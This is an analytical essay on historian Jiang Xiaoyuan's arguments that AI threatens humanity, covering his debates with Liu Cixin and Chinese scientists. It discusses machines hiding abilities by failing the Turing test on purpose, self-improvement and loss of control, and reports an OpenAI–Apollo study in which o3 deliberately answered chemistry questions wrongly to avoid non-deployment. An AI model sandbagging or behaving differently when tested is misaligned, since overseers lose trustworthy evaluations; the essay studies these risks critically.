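# Jiang Xiaoyuan's warnings that artificial intelligence threatens humanity

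## Jiang Xiaoyuan and his criticism of faith in science

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science who has argued in essays, interviews and public debates that artificial intelligence endangers humanity and that people should restrain its development. He trained in the history of astronomy and later moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he headed the institute for the history of science. He set out his position in three public exchanges: a dialogue with the novelist Liu Cixin in 2007, a newspaper interview in 2015 and a debate with scientists in Shanghai in 2017. The 2007 dialogue is mostly about what science is for and what people may give up to survive, and his later warnings about AI are hard to understand without it.

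### Scientism and the burden of proof

Jiang opposes scientism, the belief that science is the highest form of knowledge and can in principle solve every problem. He denies that science is always right and that it can solve every social problem. He also rejects the idea that technology is value-neutral, meaning that it is neither good nor bad in itself and that any harm is the fault of its users. Someone can agree with him on all of this and still accept every established result in astronomy, because the dispute is about how much authority those results give scientists outside their subject.

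The philosopher Liu Huajie (刘, 2007), in *科学不是人* ("Science Is Not a Person"), described the value-neutrality of science as a view that scientists and the public in China held widely and without much reflection. He cited the academician Yang Huanming, who had told a newspaper that science itself is not at fault when people use it for immoral ends. He also cited the science writer Zhang Kaixun, who wrote that science and technology have no value in themselves, but also that the ultimate value of science is a humane one and that science gives people dignity in nature. Liu Huajie called this a contradiction. If science deserves credit for human dignity, it is odd that it should deserve no blame for anything. Strict neutrality would deny science the credit too, and few of its defenders seem willing to accept that.

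Rejecting the idea that technology is neutral shifts the burden of proof from critics to developers. If technology is neutral, a critic of a laboratory's proposed invention can only predict that someone will misuse it in a particular way, and the natural remedy is to punish that person when it happens. Faith that science can solve every problem weakens the objection further, since later science can presumably repair any damage. Without these two assumptions, the laboratory has to explain, before it builds, why the invention is worth having and what happens if it goes wrong.

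This is a real shift, but it settles less than it may seem to. Nobody can prove that an invention will never do harm, so a developer who had to prove it could build nothing, and people also die for lack of inventions. The claim that "technology is not neutral" isn't enough to decide which technologies to stop, because a vaccine and a nerve gas both carry values in the relevant sense. A critic of scientism still needs to argue, for each technology, how bad the worst outcome is, whether people could undo it, and whether they could do without the benefit. Jiang's general position allows for such an argument about AI but doesn't supply it.

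### The dialogue with Liu Cixin

In 2007 Liu Cixin, a computer engineer by profession, was partway through the *Three-Body* trilogy (2006–2010), about a war between Earth and a neighbouring alien civilisation, which made him China's most celebrated science fiction writer. In *再現「不可見」之物* ("Representing the Invisible"), the literary scholar Song Mingwei (宋, 2016) reports that Liu admits to being a technologist and professes loyalty to scientism. Song's source is "Why is humanity still worth saving?", the text of Liu's dialogue with Jiang, which Liu later included in a book of his essays.

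The two men argued over a thought experiment in which the last few survivors of a catastrophe can stay alive only through cannibalism. Liu thought they should do it to survive, while Jiang thought they should refuse.

The case for survival depends on the survivors being the last humans. In an ordinary emergency, people who refuse to do something monstrous may die, but others live on, and the refusal means something to them. If the last humans die, nobody is left for the refusal to mean anything to. Everything humans ever wrote or discovered is lost, and so is every future person who might have been kind to another. A moral rule looks self-defeating if following it leads to the extinction of everyone able to follow it.

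The case for refusal begins with the question in the title, why humanity is worth saving. Anyone who asks this assumes that something about humanity makes it worth saving. The ability to reproduce is a poor candidate on its own, since bacteria have it too. If the answer is how people treat one another, then survivors who kill and eat a companion to save humanity destroy the reason for saving it.

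This seems too strong as a reply to the cannibalism case. People have done appalling things in famines and wars, and their grandchildren have grown up decent. The survivors' descendants would not have eaten anybody. If they read the old books and were horrified by what their ancestors had done, their horror would be fair evidence that what makes people human had survived. It would also matter a great deal whether the victim volunteered. A defender of Jiang's side has to argue either that the act does damage no later generation can repair, which is a doubtful claim about psychology, or that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. The second position is respectable and has a long history, but it gives up the claim that refusal protects humanity and holds only that the survivors should not do this, even if humanity ends.

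Liu's position also has a problem, which his story "The Micro-Era" (1999) illustrates. In the story, the descendants of humans have become as small as microbes to live on an Earth that a flash of the sun has ruined. Judged by survival alone, this is a success. Yet the micro-humans have neither sorrow nor memory, and so, as Song reads the story, they can no longer inherit what the extinct humans left. Anyone who finds that ending bleak already values survival mainly for what survives with it. The argument for eating the companion relied on the same idea when it appealed to the books and the discoveries.

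The two positions are closer than they first look. Both depend on human culture and decency having value, but they differ over whether people can abandon decency temporarily and recover it later.

That is why their other dispute, over controlling minds by technology, matters more. A starving survivor who does something terrible can still regret it, but someone whose thoughts another person controls may not be able to. If the control is thorough, the controlled population cannot decide that the emergency is over and that it wants its judgment back, because it has lost the ability to decide. Jiang's argument is much stronger here than it was over cannibalism.

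Two other Chinese writers had explored versions of the idea at about this time. Wang Jinkang's novel *Ant Life*, which Song (2015) describes in full in *After 1989*, came out in the same year as the dialogue. During the Cultural Revolution a young scientist, Yan Zhe, extracts an "altruistic element" from ants and sprays it on everyone in an isolated village. Within days the local villains become good people and everyone works willingly for the community. But just as an ant colony needs a queen, the village needs a ruler whom the spray has not changed, which makes Yan Zhe a dictator. The villagers are also altruistic only toward their own group, and they end up killing members of other communities like theirs. Yan Zhe gives up the experiment but never doubts the principle behind it, although he himself had said that no mechanism can reliably keep producing good and selfless gods.

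In Han Song's unpublished 2002 story "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", the government controls people without any emergency. In Song's summary, it sends microwaves into their homes through the television news, and the whole population gets up at night to work and shop in its sleep. By day people take pills for a tiredness they cannot explain. A small committee of leaders, who do not sleepwalk, runs the system, and one of them defends it to a young reporter as a way to keep economic growth high.

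Novels are weak evidence about what would happen, since the author picks the ending, and another writer could have given the village a wise and gentle ruler. But that objection does not apply to Yan Zhe's remark, because the remark does not depend on the plot. Mind control removes the ordinary check on bad rulers, their subjects' ability to notice and object. Anyone who proposes it needs another check that works for as long as the control lasts.

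Liu's best answer is that extinction is worse, because a people can recover from a dictatorship but not from extinction. This works against familiar dictatorships, which do fall. It works less well against one that has removed people's wish to be rid of it, because that could also be permanent, and the choice would then be between two irreversible losses.

The thought experiment also assumes that the survivors know the emergency is real and that nothing else will save them. Rulers who announce an emergency seldom have that certainty, and they have reasons to exaggerate. Chenchen Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, examines how people in Chinese online discussion use the plot and characters of Liu's trilogy to illustrate authoritarian and misogynistic politics. Zhang traces this to a dualism in the novels, which code morality, democracy and destruction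 as feminine, and reason, autocracy and survival as masculine, all under a threat that never ends. If the threat is permanent, an exception for emergencies always applies. This counts against extending Liu's answer to ordinary politics, though it does not refute his answer in the deliberately extreme case of the last survivors.

Liu's fiction is less settled than the stance he took against Jiang. Song reads the trilogy as centred on whether beings with a moral sense can survive in a universe without one. Liu's answer is ambiguous but leans towards no, and the last human survivors go on trying to keep their humanity in a war they cannot win. Liu is loyal to technology, but he is not complacent about machines. *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The Pull of Reality and the Bounds of Imagination"; Mi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records a forum in March 2026 at which an investor asked Liu whether AI might make humans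 obsolete. Liu replied that the tendency was already visible. He said that people hand over repetitive and unimportant work first, and that AI may then gradually move into more important powers and decisions. One can expect this without sharing any of Jiang's philosophy, which bears on whether to tolerate it.

### Science fiction as criticism of science

Jiang reads science fiction as criticism of science, and he later uses particular films as evidence about AI. This is unusual for a historian of science, and in China it also goes against the role the genre was long expected to play. Chinese science fiction began in the last years of the Qing dynasty as a literature of national hope that imagined submarines, flying cars and a reformed China. Ballentine (2014), in *Liu Cixin's Wandering Path to Apocalyptic Transcendence*, finds that from the beginning it also served to popularise and teach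 science. Under socialism the authorities classed it as children's literature and, as Song notes, gave it the job of spreading scientific knowledge along with correct ideology, so stories written on those terms promoted science. Writers such as Zheng Wenguang brought darker political reflections into the genre after the Cultural Revolution, but the campaign against "spiritual pollution" in the 1980s soon silenced them.

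Literary theory gives Jiang's reading some support. The critic Darko Suvin, whose definition Ballentine sets out, holds that a science fiction story is built around a "novum", a new thing that could plausibly come from real science, and that everything following from it must fit what we know about people and institutions. The reader then sees the present from outside, which makes the genre implicitly critical. On this account, a good story resembles a controlled comparison in which one technology changes and human nature stays fixed. This suits someone who doubts that technology is neutral, because the story places an invention among people as they are, with their rivalries and laziness, rather than among the responsible users assumed in the neutral view.

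But Suvin's criticism covers politics, economics and culture as well as science, and plenty of science fiction admires science without reservation. In Liu's "Mountain" (2006), for example, the heroes are metallic creatures who live in a bubble inside a planet of solid rock. They struggle outwards against every obstacle until they reach the surface and see the stars, and the story contains no warning. Jiang's account fits one strong tradition, the dystopian one that grew in the West after the World Wars and Stalinism, better than it fits the whole genre.

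A story in which a new machine works well and everyone benefits is also hard to sell, so inventions go wrong in fiction far more often than they need to in life. The number of fictional disasters therefore doesn't show how likely a real one is. A story can still show a way for things to go wrong that the designers had not considered, as *Ant Life* does with altruism that stops at the village boundary, but someone then has to find out whether the real technology could fail in the same way.

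## How he thinks machines could surpass and harm people

Jiang made his case about AI in "Is Artificial Intelligence Humanity's 'Terminator'?", a long feature by the journalist Liu Liyuan (2015) that ran in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* on 17 April 2015. The journal *Science and Technology Review* reprinted it later that year. Two of the other people Liu spoke to were much less worried. Li Jie directs a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, and Chen Zifu, who trained in computing, was a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university.

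Jiang's remarks are scattered among other people's, but together they form an argument. He argues that nothing rules out a machine more intelligent than people, and that nobody can tell when the necessary breakthrough will come. People could then lose control of the machine before they notice any change. Separately, the journalist Liu Liyuan devised a scheme that sorts worries about AI into three levels: harm from misuse and defects, a dependence on computers that empties life of meaning, and machines that turn on people. Most of what Jiang says belongs to the last level.

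### Whether a creation can exceed its creator

Jiang rejected the argument, common in 2015, that AI could never overtake human intelligence because it is an imitation of it. He said that no theorem forbids a creation from exceeding its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He granted that AI was still a very long way from surpassing people, and that experts were still discussing whether it could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. But breakthroughs in technology are unpredictable, he said, so this one might come soon. He called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things that humans were doing, and in the title of a later essay he called AI a fire that threatens human civilisation.

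Game-playing programs are a better example than children, since parents don't design their children's minds. In *The Deviation of Hermeneutics*, the philosopher Xu Yingjin (2022) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo improved by playing tens of thousands of games of Go against itself, then beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its programmers could not have beaten Lee themselves. So a machine can surpass its makers in at least one demanding skill, and the dispute has to be about how many skills this could extend to.

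Li Jie's answer was "only the ones people assign". He accepted that AI learns, but said the learning stays inside the program and the machine can improve only in its designated field. He argued that software does not think for itself and that a person has to write it. This is true of the learning procedure but much less true of its results, because someone who writes a program to study games does not necessarily know which moves it will find.

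His other argument is about values. He conceded that people can't compete with machines at tasks with a fixed goal, such as typing, translating or calculating. But he thought a computer would have no way to compare things by moral worth, as people do, and he did not believe anyone could program inspiration. He also thought that human wisdom comes from people learning in groups, so a machine might outdo one person but not a whole society. But machines can also pool what they learn, and more easily than people do. Liu Liyuan mentions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to overtake humans in 2045, counted knowledge sharing among the machines' advantages, along with speed and memory.

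Chen objected that nobody understands the brain well enough to copy it. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons joined by 100 trillion synapses, and scientists hadn't worked out even the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. A Google project could reproduce the processing of 100,000 to a million neurons, which Chen thought might not match a cat's intelligence, and nobody knew whether it used the brain's own methods. As Chen described it, a robot pouring water from a cup uses energy calculating whether each possible movement is feasible, whereas a person discards most of them without considering them. A computer that handled ten billion neurons or more would also produce more heat than engineers knew how to remove. Chen expected it to take decades, perhaps a century, to understand most of how the brain works.

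Jiang agreed that people don't know what happens inside the brain, and said this is why they call it a miracle, as they do life. Calling Apple a miracle is only a compliment, he said, because people can find out how its products work. Liu Liyuan concludes from this that if nobody knows how the brain produces consciousness, nobody can be sure that a machine won't develop it as a by-product of something else.

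Chen's argument works against only one plan, which is to build an intelligent machine by reproducing the brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had such a plan, and claimed in 2009 that he would have a complete picture of human consciousness within ten years. Other plans don't require reproducing the brain. According to Xu, AlphaGo combined a learned feel for the whole board with a fairly traditional search through possible moves, and DeepMind did not first have to find out how a Go master's neurons work. Chen was far too cautious in predicting that within thirty-odd years AI could help an ordinary person make tolerable decisions, such as which stock to buy or whether to put savings in a fixed deposit.

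Jiang's own inference still isn't strong. "Nobody can predict it" implies that it might come soon, but also that it might not come for centuries. His argument rebuts confident reassurance but leaves the probability unknown. To support his claim that AI is one of the two most dangerous things in the world, he needs either some evidence about timing or an argument that the harm would be so great that a small probability is enough.

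### From strong AI to superintelligence

Jiang divides the development of AI into stages. He said it might take decades to get from weak AI, which does particular tasks, to strong AI, which has general intelligence at about the human level. The next step, to superintelligence far beyond that of any human, would be quick. Some people predicted it would take two years, he said, and the longest forecast was thirty. If people lose control of AI, he thinks the loss will begin with strong AI and be complete by the time of superintelligence.

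He illustrates this with *Lucy*, a film about a woman whose mental powers keep growing. Her knowledge expands rapidly once she crosses a certain line, and Jiang thinks strong AI would develop into superintelligence in just this way.

The film shows rapid growth but gives no reason to expect it. Liu Liyuan takes the reason from Stephen Hawking. The NESS's *The Future Threat of AI* (2014) quotes Hawking telling the BBC that full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while slow biological evolution would hold humans back. A machine as good as a human engineer can work on improving machines. If it succeeds, the improved machine is a better engineer and makes the next improvement faster. Progress keeps accelerating only if improvements don't get harder to find just as quickly, and if the machine doesn't have to wait for new chips or slow experiments. Jiang doesn't discuss either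 condition.

Jiang exaggerated when he said everyone agreed that the last step would be fast, because at least some AI researchers thought such forecasts misrepresented their field. Two months after the interview, Wang Weilian (2015), an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published an article whose title asks whether the "singularity theory" is a scientific theory of AI or junk science. He was responding to a blog essay by Tim Urban, a politics graduate, which had spread widely on WeChat in Chinese translation that February. Wang complained that the essay mixed scientific fantasy with hand-drawn graphs that had no source or real data.

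More recently, in "Reflections on the Continuity Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the Fudan University philosopher of technology Yang Qingfeng objected that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are not stages of a single continuous process. Yang compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not quite split. One crack appears when AI changes from a tool to an agent, and another when it becomes a subject that knows things.

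If Yang is right, people can't project the speed of past progress onto the later stages, so the figures of two and thirty years lose whatever support they had. But Jiang could give up the timetable and keep most of his worry, because earlier experience does not prepare people for a break in the process, and he had said all along that they would not see the breakthrough coming.

The timetable matters to him mainly because it determines how much time people would have to react. If they start to lose control at the strong stage and have lost it by the next, they have between two and thirty years to notice and act.

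### Why the warning might come too late

Jiang had a board-game program on his computer that kept studying strong players' games over the internet. As it improved, his win rate fell below 20%. Then he found an old trick from the Ming dynasty that did not appear in the online databases, and with it he won 70% of the time.

The program kept losing to the same trick because it learned only from recorded games, which didn't include its own defeats. Jiang was interested in the remedy. A programmer could add a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who beats it repeatedly, but he asked whether the program could come up with that rule itself, without anyone having provided for it. If this ever happened, he said, it would show that AI could learn autonomously, and that would be frightening. He admitted that the idea was speculative and that there was hardly any evidence for it.

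Li Jie had drawn the same distinction, between learning inside a program and stepping outside it. Jiang accepts the distinction but doubts that machines will stay inside their programs. AlphaGo doesn't settle the matter, because it learned from its own defeats but was designed to do so. The distinction may also be less sharp than either man assumed. If a programmer tells a system to improve its results by any available method, and the system starts studying its defeats, it has invented the rule in one sense and obeyed its instructions in another. It's not obvious why the danger should depend on which description people prefer.

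Jiang said that when something like this happens, people may not recognise it at once, and by the time the signs are plain it may be too late. He once imagined that if machines rebelled, they would agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, to avoid alerting humans.

Jiang's suggestion in the interview that a machine might deliberately fail a test is clever, because a test of ability assumes that the subject is trying. A student who fails a French exam probably can't speak French, because students want to pass. But if a machine has a reason to look weak, an examiner can't tell from its answers whether it was unable to pass or chose to fail. The test therefore stops working when people most need it, once the machine is capable enough to understand what a pass would lead to.

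As a prediction about the Turing test, Jiang's idea that machines would hide their abilities did badly. Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries*, dates the milestone to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reports that many users thought it both passed the test and made it obsolete. ChatGPT did not hide its abilities, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make it talk like a person. Jiang also doesn't explain how machines could learn to plan, communicate and agree on concealment before anyone caught them, when their early attempts would presumably be clumsy. And if passing the test shows that machines are powerful while failing shows that they are hiding, no result could count against his worry.

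There is more evidence for the broader claim that a model may do worse on a test because of what it expects to follow from the result. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published experiments on this. In one, OpenAI's o3 model found a document stating that a model that scored too high in chemistry would not be deployed, and it then gave some wrong answers on purpose. The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it seems. But the researchers had designed the situation to reward a low score, and the model acted alone, with no pact between machines. They could also see what it was doing from its written reasoning. Jiang was right that a poor result can hide an ability, but people have so far been better at noticing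 this than he feared, at least where they looked and the model wrote down its reasons.

His point about lateness resembles the Collingridge dilemma, which Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University explained in Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2023): before a technology exists, regulators cannot foresee its effects, and once it exists, acting is often too late or too expensive. Liang was fairly hopeful, because people have escaped the dilemma many times. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale, and were still adding safety devices such as airbags a century later. But Liang conceded that AI was moving unusually fast, and that large generative models might turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks.

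Jiang's version of the dilemma is worse than the ordinary one. Bad brakes on a car show up in use, so engineers learn from crashes what to fix. If AI can hide its faults, or if its first serious failure leaves no chance to correct it, people can't make it safe by fixing faults as they appear, as they did with cars.

Some experts have since become similarly alarmed. The same *Wenhui Bao* article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, once thought the risks of AI were remote but now considered them serious and quite near. He added that the idea of stopping development was naive. According to Tsinghua CISS (2025), a centre for security studies in Beijing, Hinton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Hinton's warnings don't prove Jiang right, but the worry can no longer be dismissed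 as an idea a historian took from films.

### A machine without a body

Jiang argued that the internet lets robots exceed the intelligence that fits inside their bodies. In his account, Isaac Asimov wrote of a rigid limit on a robot's intelligence, because a humanoid body has limited room and engineers can only make computers so small. A connected robot escapes this limit by drawing on computers elsewhere. This was Jiang's answer to people who find robot rebellions silly, who often picture a single humanoid robot that someone could switch off.

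Liu Liyuan gives the RoboEarth project at Eindhoven as a modest real example. Four robots looked after patients in a mock hospital. One scanned a room and uploaded the map, and another robot that knew nothing about the room could then find things in it. Some people worried that as more robots of more kinds joined such a network, they would begin to evolve together.

Jiang also said that the internet could itself become an AI and do bad things without needing mechanical limbs. He cited the film *Eagle Eye* as an example of what happens after the internet gains access to cameras. He said that such an AI could order a product and have it assembled, as in the television series *Person of Interest*, and that such a super-brain could control thousands of computers.

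The claim that the internet will turn into a mind is only an assertion. Connecting computers lets them exchange data, but that doesn't explain why they would become a single agent with aims, and the films don't explain it either. The claim that an intelligent program wouldn't need a body is much stronger. The argument that a computer is harmless because it has no hands was weak even in 2015. Companies already take orders from customers they never meet, and a program that can send messages and pay can get people to do physical work for it.

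Chen, despite his doubts about the brain, was uneasy about this part. He said it is frightening that we don't know what machines will learn or how they will use it. Human knowledge is vast and contains many conflicting values, and people can't control which values a machine forms from it. This is arguably a better worry than Jiang's fear of a rebellion, because a machine that has picked up the wrong aims from the material its makers gave it could do harm without resenting anyone.

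### Whether the films mislead

Jiang relies on films and stories far more than most people would in a technical argument. He and Mu Yunqiu had just translated a selection of science fiction from the journal *Nature*. Ten or so of the stories involve AI, mostly with absurd endings and an undertone of anxiety, and Liu Liyuan suggests that worries about AI are therefore not groundless. But Jiang had also said that in the West there seems to be an unwritten rule between science fiction writers and scientists at the frontier that the writers should question research and imagine the bad futures it could bring. If there is such a rule, it is one more reason not to judge how likely AI disasters are by how often they appear in fiction.

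Xu makes the fullest case that film and television distort AI. Xu never names Jiang, but several of the criticisms apply to him. A drama needs characters the audience can care about. The real content of AI is mathematical, and no viewer will sit through five minutes on convolutional neural networks, so film-makers give the machine a human personality and values. Viewers readily attribute a mind to anything that looks a little human. Xu thinks this gives the public needless hopes and fears. Hanson Robotics' humanoid Sophia received Saudi citizenship in 2017, although it was little more than a chat program with speech recognition, a synthetic voice and an expressive face.

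Xu's complaint that films present AI as a humanoid robot doesn't weaken Jiang's argument, since Jiang insisted that a dangerous AI would not need to be one. Xu's objection to the idea of all-seeing machines is more serious. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI concludes that it must sacrifice some humans to protect the rest. Xu replies that great calculating power does not make a machine all-knowing. A machine needs a framework that comes from people, and people disagree about ethics. VIKI counts humans as consumers but overlooks that they also produce things. Xu concludes that a machine built on human wisdom can't go beyond the present limit of that wisdom and produce a flawless framework for every problem.

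That may well be true, but the danger doesn't require a flawless framework. A machine that reasons badly about the human population and can act on its conclusion is at least as alarming as one that reasons well. In response, Xu doubts that any organisation would want to develop an automatic weapons system entirely outside human control, but Jiang worried that people could lose control without wanting to.

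They also disagree about emotion. Jiang said that a chat program able to relax its customers can't be wholly ignorant of feelings, that there is no unbridgeable gap between intelligence and emotion, and that a sufficiently complex machine may come to have feelings. Xu points out that a system trained on labelled photographs can recognise a happy face without ever having been happy. Xu is right that Jiang moved too quickly from handling emotions to having them. But a machine may not need feelings to have power over people, because a program that can detect when someone is lonely and respond suitably can influence that person whether or not it feels anything.

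Xu's technical claims were soon outdated. In an article published in August 2022, Xu argued that existing techniques could hardly produce software that converses as freely as the operating system in the film *Her*. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. On that point the film-makers, who hadn't explained how such software could work, were a better guide than a philosopher who knew how existing systems worked. This doesn't make *Eagle Eye* evidence, but it suggests that the limits of current AI were a poor reason to ignore a film about the future.

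## The 2017 Shanghai debate on whether AI should be held back

On 8 July 2017 Jiang argued his case before more than 300 people at the Wenhui Forum, a public lecture series run by *Wenhui Bao*. The other speakers were Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University; Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University; and Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist who asked most of the questions. The newspaper printed a transcript of the round table ten days later, and the next day *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2017) carried Wei's lecture and the audience's questions.

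AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, China's best Go player, 3–0 that May, but Wei was not very impressed. He reassured the audience that AI solved narrow problems by unconnected methods. He said a computer would break down if given the puzzle about chickens and rabbits in a cage (ten heads, thirty legs, how many of each?) in words instead of equations. Within a few years chatbots could solve such puzzles easily, but most of the debate didn't depend on Wei's claim.

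### Jobs

Jiang said that when the public worries about unemployment, AI experts give the classic answer that a new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. He said they also claim that AI will one day be able to do more than 90% of jobs. His argument consisted mainly of asking whether the new jobs are part of that 90%.

It is a good question, because the classic answer relies on experience with machines that could each do only a few things. A weaver who lost work to a loom could learn a job that no loom could do. If a machine can learn most jobs, it can probably learn many of the new ones too, so new jobs won't necessarily go to people. But the 90% refers to jobs that exist now, and nobody knows what share of future jobs a machine could do. People may also prefer a human nurse or teacher even when a machine is competent. Jiang did not say which experts gave the figure. Wei cited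 a lower one, Hawking's forecast that machines would replace half of 750 occupations within twenty years, and thought that even this underestimated how complicated the jobs were.

A personnel manager in the audience described a solar panel factory in Hangzhou where robot arms had cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80. The manager said efficiency had risen, but the remaining workers were less careful than those of twenty or thirty years earlier and often missed faults. Wei called such losses growing pains that industry might have to bear, and pointed out that many factories ran short of workers during the Spring Festival, when migrant workers went home. Two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences took a similar view that month. In Zhu Yehua's (2017) survey of opinion in *Science and Technology Review*, Wang Feiyue says that AI has changed workers' roles without putting them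 out of work, and Yi Jianqiang says that work will take new forms. This fits the 80 people in Hangzhou, who now had to program and read equipment data, but not the 220 or more who were no longer in the workshop.

Jiang advised local governments not to encourage industrial robots that only cut costs, but he accepted robots that improve production technology. The advice is moderate because it would withdraw official support without banning anything, but officials would find the distinction hard to apply. The Hangzhou arms both cut costs and improved the technology, and any factory that wants a subsidy could claim to be upgrading. Lower costs also benefit the people who buy the panels.

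Jiang then went much further, saying that widespread unemployment must lead to irreversible instability and eventually even to AI destroying humanity. He explained the instability when he answered the personnel manager, saying that people without work might live comfortably or create things, but might also use their unlimited time to store up discontent. That could happen, but children, students and pensioners don't work either and rarely threaten public order, so a lot depends on whether the unemployed have an income and some standing. Jiang also asked whether existing institutions could cope with a society in which most people don't work, which is the better form of his worry. He gave no reason why unrest over lost jobs would lead to AI destroying humanity.

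### Merging with machines

Zhou Meijiang, who worked for an aerospace company, asked why the speakers kept setting people against machines when the two might evolve together. Jiang replied that some people were already promising that merging with machines would turn humans into gods. He thought merging might only be a gentle way of eliminating humans.

He argued that people know who they are because they remember their lives, so someone with implanted memories might no longer know who they were. Implanted memories, he said, are among the first things people discuss when they talk about merging with machines. A machine joined to a person's brain could also let somebody else control that person's thoughts. The person would then be gone, even though the body was still alive.

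The technology has some basis in experiment. Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the Risks of AI") how Gisella Vetere mapped the brain circuits behind a natural memory, then created an artificial one in another animal by stimulating its brain cells. Moving a whole mind into a machine, an idea another questioner had raised, would be far harder, and Lin and Wei both doubted it was possible. Lin said that building a conscious robot would not mean anyone could transfer a consciousness into it.

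Still, a false memory doesn't destroy a person. Most people remember some things that never happened, and they stay themselves because they can correct the mistake using their other memories, their friends and their old letters. Jiang's argument requires the false memories to be so extensive that nothing is left to check them against, and someone to have a motive for implanting them. Under those conditions, his objection is the one he had made to Liu Cixin ten years earlier, that people under thorough mental control can't decide to end it. This is a strong objection to implants that someone else can rewrite, but it has little force against a device that restores movement or hearing and leaves memory alone.

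### Raising a tiger

Jiang referred to one of Wei's slides, on the difficulty of assigning guilt when a driverless car causes an accident, and asked what Wei could do about these dangers, since he could see them. Wei said researchers still understood the dangers poorly and would therefore keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether he saw no problem with that. "There is indeed a problem," Wei said, and gave an example.

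Wei gave the example of a car that has to know whether a traffic light is red. A camera should be enough, but the many other red and green things on the street confuse it. An engineer might instead give every junction an internet address, so that the car can find its position by satellite and look up the state of the light. This is perfect in theory, but anyone who hacks the site can change the signal and cause a crash. Wei said the designer will try it anyway, because nobody has tried it before.

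Jiang had long compared AI to a tiger that people raise until it endangers them. He said someone always takes comfort in the thought that "the tiger is still small" (in translation) and far from eating anybody. He thought it more reasonable to consider the dangers before deciding whether to keep a tiger. Wei answered that while risks are small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether something is difficult and whether it can work.

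Wei and Jiang agreed that the tiger was small. Wei concluded that it was safe to continue, while Jiang concluded that it was still easy to stop. Jiang's inference is sound for tigers because everyone knows what a cub grows into, but in 2017 nobody knew what AI would grow into. Engineers also learn a good deal about a technology's faults by building it, as they learned that cameras confuse shop signs with traffic lights. But Wei's own example weakens his case. He had found the hacking risk just by thinking about it, before anyone built the system, and he expected the designer to go ahead regardless, so the obstacle wasn't ignorance. Still, the sensible response is probably to keep a camera as a check on the internet signal rather than give up driverless cars.

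Lin defended research on other grounds, saying that the harm undoubtedly comes from the people who use science, not from scientists. Jiang rejects the general view that science is value-neutral, and the traffic light is a good case against it, since the hacker does the harm through a weakness that the designer knowingly left open. Lin's argument is weaker still if a machine acts against everyone's wishes, because then there may be no user to blame. Yuan Wei, a Marxist writer on AI, agrees with Lin that AI's benefits and risks come from how people use it, but holds that this use depends on the mode of production, which makes punishing individual users seem a rather small remedy.

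The legal scholar Feng Xiang brought capital into the argument more directly at the Wenhui Forum in April 2019. He said that people have conflicting interests and so will train machines in different values, and that the first principle of capitalist society is self-interest. Feng thought a machine that learned this principle would pursue its own interests, and that this would be the beginning of humanity's destruction. He offers a reason why machines might rebel, which is missing from Jiang's talk of rebellion. But his argument requires the further assumption that a machine trained to make money for its owner would come to want money for itself.

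When a reporter asked Lin why he expected more good than evil from science, he replied that humans had built weapons of mass destruction and were still here. He added that earlier extinctions had environmental causes and that no species had caused its own. This is weak evidence, because no earlier species had nuclear weapons, people have had them only since 1945, and nobody would be around to ask the question if humans had wiped themselves out.

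Lin also thought that philosophy should give way wherever scientific practice can test a claim. Jiang could have pointed out that nobody can test by experiment whether a technology will destroy humanity and then report the result. Instead he appealed to Hawking's late view that science offers only pictures of the world, which seems beside the point.

### A legal limit at consciousness

Wei did accept one limit. Governments had legislated on cloning, he said, and AI might need similar laws. Researchers could go on simulating calculation, reasoning and memory, but they might have to hold back when they reached consciousness. Like Jiang, he drew examples from films, in his case *I, Robot* and *A.I.* Jiang repeated his suggestion that a malicious machine might fail the Turing test on purpose. Lin disagreed with Wei. He expected conscious robots to become a major direction of research and countries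 to devote large resources to it.

To enforce Wei's limit, an inspector would have to recognise consciousness, and Wei himself told the audience that nobody knew how consciousness arises physically. The computer scientist Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, discussed machine consciousness in a June 2026 interview, Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (智东西, 2026). He says that consciousness in the narrow human sense has not appeared, but that AI already responds as though it were conscious. It isn't clear whether Wei's law would have stopped anything by then. Wang Yanyu regards a machine that wakes up and decides to dominate people as a philosophical idea with little scientific content. He worries instead about systems that form new goals and act on them, which offers a more practical test because an inspector can at least look for that in what a system does.

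Wei's comparison with the life sciences faced a hard test in November 2018, when He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 122 Chinese scientists condemned him the same day and hundreds more soon signed their statement. The bioethicist Au Kit-sing (区, 2020), in *2020 再看基因編輯嬰兒* ("Gene-Edited Babies Revisited in 2020"), recounts that official investigators found he had raised his own money and deliberately evaded supervision. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Au objected that treating the affair as one man's crime did not solve the problem of governing research. The health commission had drafted rules in February 2019 that would class gene editing as high-risk and require registration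 of human trials, but nearly a year later Au had heard of no further progress.

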